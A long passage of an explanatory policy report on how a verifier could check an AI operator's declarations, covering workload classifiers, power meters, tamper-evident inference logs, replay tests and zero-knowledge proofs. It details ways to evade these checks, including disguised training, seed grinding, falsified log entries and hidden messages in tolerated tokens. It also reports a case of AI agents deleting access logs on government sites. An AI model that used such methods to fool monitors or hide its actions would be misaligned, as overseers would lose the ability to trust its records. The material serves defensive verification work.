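If forging fails, the operator can change the training job itself. Rahman and Tajdari simulated a five-round contest, designing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. The disguises included slowing the chip, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and mixing training with up to twenty times as much inference. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked and ran a copy of it, training only while the copy classified the job as harmless. At first, this and similar tricks hid up to 94% of the training. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been retrained on, and 43–87% of the training under a disguise left out of the retraining.

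Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when it had not been trained on the disguise, because traffic between the chips provided extra evidence. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the experiments used at most eight chips, and none of the multi-chip disguises were designed with knowledge of the classifier.

The disguise Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The operator hid short LoRA updates among stretches of ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence that they could detect disguises they did not think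 of. LoRA is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a large new one, so this disguise is more useful for secretly altering a served model than for hiding a very large training run.

Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, but Kimpson and colleagues found one that did not slow training. Of the eight strategies they tested against the facility meter, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than a quarter of the five-minute windows. The chips stay busy throughout, but the model learns less from each piece of data.

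Kimpson and colleagues explain the loss with a standard approximation, in which a step on *B* batches of data makes *B* / (*B* + *N*) of the progress of an ideal step. In their test model *N* was about 14, so a step on 8 batches makes 36% of the ideal progress, or 4.5% per batch, while a step on 64 batches makes 82%, or 1.3% per batch. The most effective disguise therefore needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after they retuned the training settings. They measured this on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figure for a frontier model could be quite different.

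Longer observation makes detection more likely, but only up to a point. Against the most effective disguise, the meter detected 44% of simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the rest showed no sign that they would have been detected with more time. Repeated checks help when errors are random, but a disguise that suits a particular run can succeed in every observation window.

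An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so the meter shows a flat load. Power companies have legitimate reasons to want this, since large swings in demand strain the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries.

### Ten thousand chips in the serving share

Suppose the operator in the example can hide training on 5% of its 200,000 chips. If each of these 10,000 chips has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% of it for 30 days, the total is

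10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This is just above the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the operator would still be using 130,000 of the declared 140,000 chips to serve customers.

Disguising the run would lengthen it. The same training would take 42 to 98 days with the speed losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, and about 58 days with the 93% penalty. Rahman and Tajdari consider such slowdowns unviable at frontier scale. That may be true for a company that has to compete on price, but a government that badly wanted the model might well accept a run of two or three months.

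If Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.1% applied to the 140,000 serving chips, the classifier would flag about 4,300 of them at any moment even if the operator were honest. That is too many to investigate one by one, so the verifier would have to look for a change in the total. If 10,000 of the chips were training under a disguise that the classifier caught 43% of the time, it would flag about 8,300 chips, a clear excess. If it caught only 6%, the rate for the best disguise before the classifier was retrained, it would flag about 4,600. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would explain that difference.

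A single meter for the whole site might miss a training run on 5% of the operator's chips. Kimpson and colleagues mostly simulated a hidden run that used 90% of a facility's peak computing power, and they tested none below 20%. Their model of an honest facility already includes small permitted training runs that together use 5%. If the hidden run's 10,000 chips were all in one hall with its own meter, the run would dominate that meter's reading, so the verifier would do better with meters on separate halls or rows.

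### When training consists largely of inference

Some ways of improving a model combine training and inference, which classification treats as separate. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it often takes up much of the computing.

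Suppose, for illustration, that a run trains once on all the text it generates, so that generation takes one unit of arithmetic and training takes three. If the chips do arithmetic ten times more slowly while generating, because they wait for data from memory, generation takes up 10 of every 13 chip-hours, or 77%. An operator could put the two activities on separate groups of chips. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 7,700 would then be doing inference, and a classifier would correctly classify their work as inference, even though the whole cluster was improving one model.

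Synthetic data create a similar difficulty. A developer may have one model write problems and worked solutions, then train another model on them. Producing the data involves only inference, so no classifier could correctly label it as training. It can also cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of offline inference may run in step and produce a periodic pattern like that of training.

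External network traffic could help distinguish serving customers from generating training data. If the average answer were 4 kilobytes, the declared 10 billion answers a day would send 40 terabytes out of the data centre, while an operator generating data for its own use would send out very little. However, a dishonest operator could add meaningless encrypted traffic, so a normal volume would be weak evidence of real customers. The declaration also has to state whether generating training data counts as training. Otherwise, an operator can describe most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference without lying.

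### From shares to the rest of the declaration

Classification can test the operator's percentages better than any other part of the declaration. If the classifier catches a proportion *d* of training and wrongly flags a proportion *a* of other work, then a flagged share *f* implies a true training share of (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*). With Rahman and Tajdari's figures of 98.9% for *d* and 3.1% for *a*, a verifier who saw 22.2% of the chips flagged would estimate that 20% were training. This would fit the declared research share if all the research were training. The estimate depends on knowing *d*, which falls when training is well disguised.

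The result would still leave the research share largely unexplained. The declaration permits research, so finding training there would not prove a violation, and a verifier would need to know how large each run was and what it produced. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter cannot identify which run a beat belongs to or measure the run's size. To check individual jobs and not just broad categories, a verifier would also need to predict how much power each declared job should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

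Ansari rates workload classification as ready for use where operators cooperate, but says it still needs engineering work to withstand evasion. Avellar and Grunewald leave it out of their list of checks that the US could introduce for chip exports within about a year. It already seems good enough to help a domestic regulator decide which clusters to ask about. The published tests do not justify treating meter readings that show no sign of training as proof that a rival government did none.

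Workload classification cannot identify the model, the customer or the purpose. An altered model with the same design and size would have nearly the same power use and network traffic as the declared one. A request from an army also looks like one from a hospital when observed from outside. The verifier needs records of the requests to check these parts of the declaration.

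## Keeping inference logs that cannot be changed later

An inference log is the operator's record of each request and the model's answer. In the invented declaration, this log grows by 10 billion entries a day. A useful entry holds enough information for someone else to rerun the request later, as in this invented example.

| Field | Example | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A long report, with an instruction to rank its items by urgency | The exact input for a rerun |
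| Answer | The ranked list | The output a rerun should reproduce |
| Model version | A hash of the file of weights | Ties the answer to the declared model |
| Account | Customer 48213 | Leads to the customer file |
| Time | 14:02:07, chip group 611 | Assigns the work to particular chip-hours |
| Sampling seed | 918273 | Repeats the random choices |
| Batch | The 31 other requests processed alongside it | Repeats the conditions on the chips |
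| Software settings | Code versions, and how the model was split across chips | Repeats the rounding of numbers |

The last three fields matter because the same model can answer the same request differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks at random among the likely ones. The computer generates these random picks from a number called the seed, so using the same seed again repeats them.

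Chips also process requests in batches. Some models send each request through one of several specialised parts, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the prover record its seeds and the verifier repeat whole batches. If the verifier chose 3,000 entries from batches of 32, the operator would have to hand over up to 96,000 requests, most of them from customers nobody meant to examine.

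### Why the operator's log is only a claim

The operator writes the log with its own software and stores it on its own disks. An administrator could delete the army's entries or replace each with a harmless request, and the edited file would look the same as an unedited one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that existing monitoring products for AI agents assume a cooperative operator, who both produces the records and reads them.

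Computer scientists have long worked on the related problem of protecting a computer's log from an intruder who later takes over the machine. *VCT* (2026) traces the approach to a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that uses a hash to link each entry to the one before. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for language models, in which a program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that does not match.

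An operator that intends to cheat is in a stronger position than an intruder, because it controls the computer from the start. It can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and the chain will still pass the check. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a hash that the operator cannot alter or withdraw.

### Handing over one short hash

The operator could commit to its log in five steps:

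1. It writes an entry for each request, adds a random value and computes the hash.
2. Once a minute it joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
3. It immediately sends the root and the number of entries to the verifier, who notes the time of arrival.
4. It keeps the entries themselves, which the verifier doesn't see.
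5. Later the verifier picks entries at random, and the operator opens them by supplying their contents and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root.

A tree of four entries with the hashes 41, 18, 73 and 60 shows how this exposes a change. The tree combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the operator rewrites entry 3 after sending the root.

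| | When the operator sends the root | After it rewrites entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four entries | 41, 18, 73, 60 | 41, 18, **26**, 60 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 55 | 55 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 57 | **13** |
| Root | 79 | **62** |

The verifier has held the number 79 since the start. If it picks entry 3, the operator has to supply that entry, the hash of entry 4 (60) and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 (55). The verifier hashes the original entry to get 73, combines that with 60 to get 57, and combines 57 with 55 to get 79. The same steps on the rewritten entry give 26, then 13, then 62, which does not match 79. The verifier does not see the contents of the other three entries in either case.

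An operator could easily cheat the toy rule by claiming that entry 4 had the hash 94, which would bring the root back to 79. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose 256-bit hashes make this kind of cheating infeasible in practice.

At the declared rate, one minute's tree would contain about 7 million entries. Checking one entry takes 23 other hashes, or 736 bytes, whereas in a simple chain it could require recomputing millions of entries. The method is well established elsewhere. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces it to 1991 work on time-stamping documents, and notes that it is used across the internet in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates. Its use for inference logs between rival governments remains untested.

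Frequent roots matter because the operator can freely edit an entry until it sends the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues also include the previous root in each new one, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. They publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In their test, publishing 1,000 roots cost $2.30, so publishing one a minute would cost about $3.30 a day. They think a public ledger is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. Two states with a treaty could agree on an intermediary in advance, or the verifier could sign a receipt for each root.

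The first step needs the random value because many answers are shorter than seven tokens. Without it, Cankaya and colleagues calculate, one specialised chip could recover any meaningful text that short from its hash within a month.

A verifier also needs a rule for entries that the operator cannot produce intact. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* would treat a missing entry, or one that does not match its hash, as an outright failure. But customers delete conversations, and *VCT* argues that a single linear log cannot represent legitimate deletions. If the rule excused deleted entries, the operator could claim that a customer had asked to delete any entry the verifier picked. Requiring the operator to log each deletion when it happens would at least stop it from inventing a request after the verifier picks an entry.

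### How many entries to open

Let *p* be the share of entries that are false. One random pick hits a true entry with probability 1 − *p*. All of *k* independent picks hit true entries with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,000, this comes to 95%. If 0.1% or more of the log were false, 3,000 checks would all come out clean less than 5% of the time. The size of the log does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks give the same confidence for 10 billion entries as for 10 million. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3/*p* checks.

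| False share of the log | False entries a day in the example | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.000001% | 100 | 300 million |

The second row shows both the usual argument for random checks and their main weakness. An operator that passes 3,000 checks may still have up to 10 million false entries a day, which would occupy only about 140 of its chips. That is probably too few chips for a large hidden project, but it is far more than an army would need to choose targets.

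Repeated draws are more likely to catch a violation that goes on for a long time. Suppose an army office sends 100,000 requests a day and all of their log entries are false. A daily draw of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including at least one of them, but over 100 days the chance rises to 95%. If the office sends 100 such requests a day, the chance is still only about 1% after a year. A verifier that already suspects an account has a much better chance if it draws from that account alone, since 3,000 picks would then cover far more of its traffic.

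As with random checks on accounts, the chance of detection drops if the verifier fails to recognise some of the false entries it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. The figures also assume that the operator cannot predict the picks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study thieves who smuggle a model's weights out inside ordinary answers. They call this condition critical, because a thief who knows which answers the auditor will examine can hide the weights in the others. The verifier meets the condition by picking entries only after it receives the root. If the operator fears that the verifier will target particular customers, the two can pick entries together. Each commits to a random number, both then reveal their numbers, and the combination decides the pick. Cankaya and colleagues use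 this coin-flip method for a different purpose in their network device.

Honest operators will fail some checks too. If faulty disks damage one entry in 100,000, a verifier that draws 3,000 entries a day will hit a damaged one about 11 times a year. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off violations as faults. The verifier could wait for several failures before it acts, but it would then need many more draws. If 1% of entries are false, finding at least one with 99% confidence takes 460 draws, while finding at least 100 takes 12,460, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

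### What it costs to keep the entries

Suppose that the average request in the example takes up 8 kilobytes, the answer 4 and the other fields half a kilobyte.

| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, kept by the operator | 125 terabytes | 46 petabytes |
| Hashes of the entries, kept by the operator | 320 gigabytes | 117 terabytes |
| One root a minute, kept by the verifier | 46 kilobytes | 17 megabytes |

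A year of entries would fit on about 1,630 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 per drive, these would cost about €815,000, before backup copies, servers and electricity. Hashing would be no obstacle either, because the log grows by less than 12 gigabits a second and Cankaya and colleagues cite a circuit that hashes 34 gigabits a second.

Their own estimate is much higher because they deliberately assumed the least efficient case, in which every token leaves the data centre in its own 200-byte wrapper and the prover stores all of it. For 100,000 chips this gives 1,260 petabytes a year, plus 200 petabytes of hashes. Even then, they estimate that the drives for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

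*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing model providers, would also record the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens, at about 1 kilobyte per token. With 1,000 tokens per answer, the operator in the example would add 10 petabytes a day, 80 times as much data as the rest of the log. *IMMACULATE* would let the provider delete these records after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

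The operator could also keep only a sample. Baker and colleagues warn against letting the operator select entries by a rule such as "keep every entry whose hash falls in a certain range", because it could make tiny changes to an entry until the hash fell where it wanted. They prefer that the verifier choose entries blindly from the hashes and that the operator store only those. In the example, 3,000 entries a day would take less than 40 megabytes, but nobody could later examine the rest. Cankaya sees long storage as a deterrent in itself, since a cheating operator would have to anticipate what better software might find in old records.

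### What developers keep today

Commercial practice falls far short of keeping permanent records. Darinor's security blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps API logs for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping usage logs for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over several sessions, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. The developers use these logs for their own monitoring, and neither source mentions a commitment to an outside party.

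Customers' objections are a bigger obstacle to keeping logs than storage costs. Global Security Mag reports that Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces among others, pressed Anthropic for irrevocable zero-retention guarantees before offering its newest model. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and the consultancy Booz Allen barred staff from using the commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. The customers most likely to insist on leaving no log therefore include defence contractors, whose requests matter most to the claim about military targets. A verifier could still receive hashes of their requests, but without the stored text, the hashes would show only that requests had been made.

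Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers keep their own logs and produce them on request. This could work for a hospital, but a defence ministry hiding a forbidden use could not be trusted to keep the evidence. They also suggest keeping data for only a few days when the checks find no discrepancies. The verifier would then have to choose its samples quickly, and the data would be gone if suspicions arose later.

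Logs of requests and answers are not enough for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, opening websites or calling other programs. Bindschaedler and colleagues would record each action with

- the action the model proposed, the safety rules that checked it, and any human approval;
- the command that actually ran and what it changed;
- the documents and code the agent relied on;
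- the agent, if any, that delegated the task.

They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Their prototype added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as expected from the mathematics of hashing. Their search test was more informative. When they looked for tasks that one agent had passed to another, an ordinary text search returned relevant records only 7.7% of the time, while a search by field returned only relevant records.

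A 2026 case shows why such records matter and how easily they can be lost. The digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which draws on the Financial Times, the agents used temporary email inboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, and then deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. Investigators could still tell which sites the agents had visited and how they had fetched the data, but not whether the agents had meant to hide their tracks or had only worked around the limits of a test.

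If the operator had sent out root hashes of its log as the agents worked, a later deletion from that log would have been obvious, though the hashes could not have restored the deleted text. They also would not have covered the records at Urlquery, which belonged to another company. An agent's log therefore has to go to storage that the agent cannot reach, as Darinor recommends, and an investigator also needs the records of the services the agent used.

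### Missing requests and false entries

A commitment fixes only what the operator chose to log. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder, and say that it cannot guarantee entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. If the operator itself is dishonest, that includes every entry. If the operator never logs the army's requests, every root will still match and the verifier will find nothing wrong in its samples, however many entries it opens.

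Customers could help find omissions. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider returns a commitment with each answer, and a customer who kept it could later demand proof that the log contains the matching entry. A verifier could also open accounts under ordinary names, send requests and look for them in the log. If the operator dropped 1% of requests at random, 300 such tests would probably reveal it. But an operator hiding the army's requests would drop only those and log the rest, including the tests, and the army would not report the missing entries. To find these omissions, a verifier needs evidence from outside the log, such as hashes of the traffic made by a network tap.

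An operator can also log every request but falsify some entries before hashing them. Rinberg and colleagues describe a server that records the answer the model would have given while sending out something else. Rerunning the request would reproduce the logged answer, so the fraud would be detected only if somebody compared the log with what the server actually sent. A simpler method is to record an army's requests under a hospital's account number. The text, the model and the answer are then all genuine, so the entry passes both the hash check and a rerun.

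## Testing whether the declared model produced the logged answers

A matching hash does not show that the declared model produced the logged answer. A verifier can test this by having a computer it trusts rerun the request on the declared weights and comparing the result with the log, a method researchers call replay.

For a single entry, such as the long report whose items the customer wanted ranked by urgency, a replay would go like this:

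1. The operator supplies the entry, the rest of its batch and the file of weights. The verifier checks that each matches a hash it already holds.
2. The computer loads the weights with the logged seed and software settings.
3. It reads the request and the logged answer together, and works out at each position which token the model would have written next.
4. The verifier scores the positions where the logged token is a different one.

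The third step is faster than generating the answer again, because a chip can process known text many tokens at a time but has to generate new text one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

Replay takes little compute even without this gain. At 1.2 seconds of chip time per request, 3,000 replays would need about one chip-hour, or 32 chip-hours if each replay repeated a batch of 32 requests.

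Replay tests an answer against whichever weights the operator committed to, so the verifier must know the hash of the approved model. Otherwise, the operator could commit to an altered model and pass every test. Replay also cannot catch bad behaviour that a developer trained into the approved weights.

### Why an honest answer may not repeat

Chips store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

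The order in which a model adds numbers depends on the batch size, the type of chip, the software, and how many chips share the work. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and everything the model writes after that may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

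Reusing the seed and the logged batch removes part of the variation. Special software can remove more by making each result independent of the other requests in the batch. On one type of chip with one version of the program, the answers are then identical every time, so the verifier only has to check whether they match. Karvonen and colleagues still expect verifiers to need statistical tests, because operators use several types of chip and customize their software.

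The operator should also be prevented from choosing the seed, because it could try one seed after another until the model gives the answer the operator wants. With 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of obtaining a one-word answer that the model would give only once in 1,000 times. The declared model would still reproduce the logged answer from the logged seed. This method can't make the declared model reproduce a long text by another model, but it could bias a yes-or-no decision. Solberg (2026) prevents it in *Sable*, a preprint on proving inference, by deriving the seed from a random number that the customer supplies.

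Some differences come from mistakes. Anthropic's service once had a bug for weeks that stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving Kimi K2, an open model, matched the developer's own version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model calls other programs. A verifier replaying logs from these services would have found real departures from the declared model, even though no one intended to deceive.

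### Scoring the tokens that differ

Karvonen and colleagues designed a score for these differences called Token-DiFR. It relies on a way of picking tokens that much of today's software uses. The model gives every possible next token a number, the logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. The software adds a random number to each logit, scaled by a setting called temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same ones, and only the logits can differ.

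The score for a position is the highest total the verifier finds, minus the total of the token in the log:

*δ* = max<sub>*i*</sub>(*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T g<sub>i</sub>*) − (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* + *T g<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *ℓ* is a logit, *g* is a random number, *T* is the temperature and *t* is the logged token. The following is an invented example of one position, with three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1.

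| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 4.00 | 0.30 | 4.30 | 0.05 |
| "critical" | 3.90 | 0.45 | 4.35 | 0 |
| "minor" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 3.25 |

Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.05 but not a score of 3.25. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

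To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups for each of three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. One set-up was the reference, four varied the chips or software as an honest operator might, and four contained a deliberate fault:

- weights rounded to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run;
- lower precision in the memory that holds the conversation so far;
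- a temperature of 1.1 where the declaration said 1.0;
- the wrong seed.

Detection was scored by AUC, for which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of faulty from correct runs, counting only results with at most 1% false alarms. Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting the lower-precision memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly faulty model still produces the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time. A one-line answer would be too short to judge, but if answers average 1,000 tokens, one logged answer would normally be enough to detect the 4-bit weights, and up to five would be enough for the lower-precision memory.

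The method also withstood a simple attack. A verifier without the seed can still measure how likely the logged tokens are under the declared model, on average. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of the faulty models until this average matched the honest model's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

Results were weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average score no longer detected the wrong temperature or a rare bug in choosing tokens. Using the same chips and software for the original run and the replay solved the problem, and so did a score that gives more weight to rare large differences. Karvonen and colleagues also left one program out of the honest group for this model, because its differences from the reference were about as large as those from the lower-precision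 memory. Two states would have to agree in advance which chips and programs count as honest, and a more permissive list would give the operator more room to cheat.

The faults did not include a model retrained for a forbidden purpose, the substitution that matters most for the claim about military targets. A model fine-tuned to choose targets would probably give different answers from the original on military requests but similar answers on most others. To detect this, the replays would have to include some of the military requests, which a random sample of the log could easily miss.

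Anyone can already use the method on an open model by sending questions to a provider with the temperature set to zero and replaying the answers on a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with companies that serve an 8-billion-parameter model. Checking a closed model requires the developer's cooperation because nobody else has the weights.

### What replay still lets through

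A replay has to tolerate rounding, so it must sometimes accept either of two tokens. An operator can use that freedom to send a hidden message, for example by writing the first token for a 0 and the second for a 1. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data a thief could smuggle out this way if a verifier checks replayed answers with a score like Token-DiFR. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden messages could use less than 0.5% of the text's information capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check.

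A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so 0.5% of that is slightly under 0.1 bit per token, but the total depends on traffic. The invented operator sends out 10 billion answers of about 1,000 tokens a day, and 0.5% of the capacity of those answers is about 107 gigabytes. If the operator controlled all of its servers, it could send out a terabyte in under ten days. It owns the weights and has no need to steal them, but it could use the same channel to send out the results of undeclared work.

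The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the abstract gives it as below 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) and the list of contributions as 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%). If the rate applies to single tokens, a verifier replaying 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each day would see 30,000 false alarms a day at the higher rate or 300 at the lower. This work and *DiFR* share four authors and use the same kind of score, so they do not confirm each other as work from two independent groups would.

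### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

As a model processes a token, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. An operator could log compressed activations as evidence of the computation. In Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, the operator compresses each list to a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. The verifier later recomputes the activations, compresses them with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two results.

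Activations contain far more detail than tokens, so this test needs much less text. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it doesn't need a shared seed. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which would add about 80 terabytes a day to the invented operator's log of 125 terabytes a day. Activation-DiFR needed less than 1 byte per token in easy cases, or under 10 terabytes a day for the same operator. In its hardest case, with different chips on each side, it needed 7.25 bytes per token.

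Matching fingerprints show that the declared model produces the logged activations when it reads the text, but not that it generated the text. An operator could write an answer by hand or take one from another model, feed it to the declared model, log the resulting activations and pass the test. Karvonen and colleagues call a match a proof that the record can be reconstructed, as opposed to a proof that the generation was authentic.

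The weakness matters less if the operator cheats to save money, because it still has to run the declared model to obtain the fingerprints, which is most of the cost. But a government that wants to hide a forbidden model would pay for the extra run. Token-DiFR is stronger here because it tests whether the declared model would have chosen each token. A perfect score does not establish which machine produced the answer or when, but it does mean the declared model would have given that answer.

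### Proving a computation without showing the weights

Replay and fingerprints both require somebody to load the weights and read the customer's text. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the usual construction in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The operator commits to the weights, then writes every step of the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, using lookups in a table of allowed values for functions that are awkward to write this way. A verifier can then test billions of equations with a few random questions.

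Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the operator prove the value of such a sum without the verifier adding up the terms. Suppose the operator has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they total 17. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

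1. The operator adds up the terms for both values of *y* and sends the result, 8 + *x*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they make 17.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4. The operator's expression gives 12, so the terms with *x* = 4 must now total 12.
3. The operator sends those terms as −1 + 14*y*. With *y* at 0 and 1 this gives −1 and 13, which total 12.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 10, and gets 139. It then has the operator open the commitment at (4, 10), where *f* is also 139.

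An operator that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false expression in the first round, such as 8 + 2*x*. This agrees with the true expression only at *x* = 0. If any other value is drawn, the operator has to keep sending false expressions, and the last value will almost certainly fail to match the commitment. Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range, so the chance that a false total passes is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

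Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot because the operator has to account for every intermediate number in the model's computation. According to Xia and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that estimate counts the full 803 seconds for every token.

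At zkLLM's rate, proving 3,000 log entries a day would take 3,000 × 803 ≈ 2.4 million GPU-seconds, or 28 GPUs running around the clock. Entries in the invented log would average about 3,000 tokens including the request, which would raise the number to about 41 GPUs. An operator with 200,000 chips could easily spare that many. A bigger obstacle was that nobody could produce such proofs for much larger models.

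### Proof systems in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a much faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The announcement mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Developers also have their own reasons to want such proofs. For example, *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that insiders might tamper with a deployed model.

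FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one Nvidia H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. If each of the 3,000 daily entries fit within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in under eight hours.

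Proving all of an operator's work is still impractical. Anthropic found that proving takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time that ordinary software needs to read the same text. At 72 times, the invented operator would need about 10 million chips in addition to its 140,000 serving chips. The true ratio for serving would be lower, because writing text takes longer than reading it, but even a tenth of that ratio would require about a million more chips. FlashProve also has to repeat a 39-minute preparation after about 16 million requests, which the invented operator receives in little more than two minutes. At 3,000 proofs a day, one preparation would last more than 14 years.

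Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists restrictions that Anthropic itself acknowledges:

- FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and only models that activate part of their network for each token.
- It covers a whole-number version of the model that always picks the likeliest token.
- The time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

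Anthropic's researchers proved in Lean, a formal proof language, that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked only one token per request, though checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to the speed.

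The whole-number version makes an existing log hard to prove, because ordinary models use rounded decimals and proofs need exact arithmetic. Ticong reports that, of 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model, none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest operator would therefore fail a strict check on all 192. The operator could serve the whole-number model from the start, with some loss of quality, or the verifier could accept tokens other than the first choice, which would give a dishonest operator more freedom.

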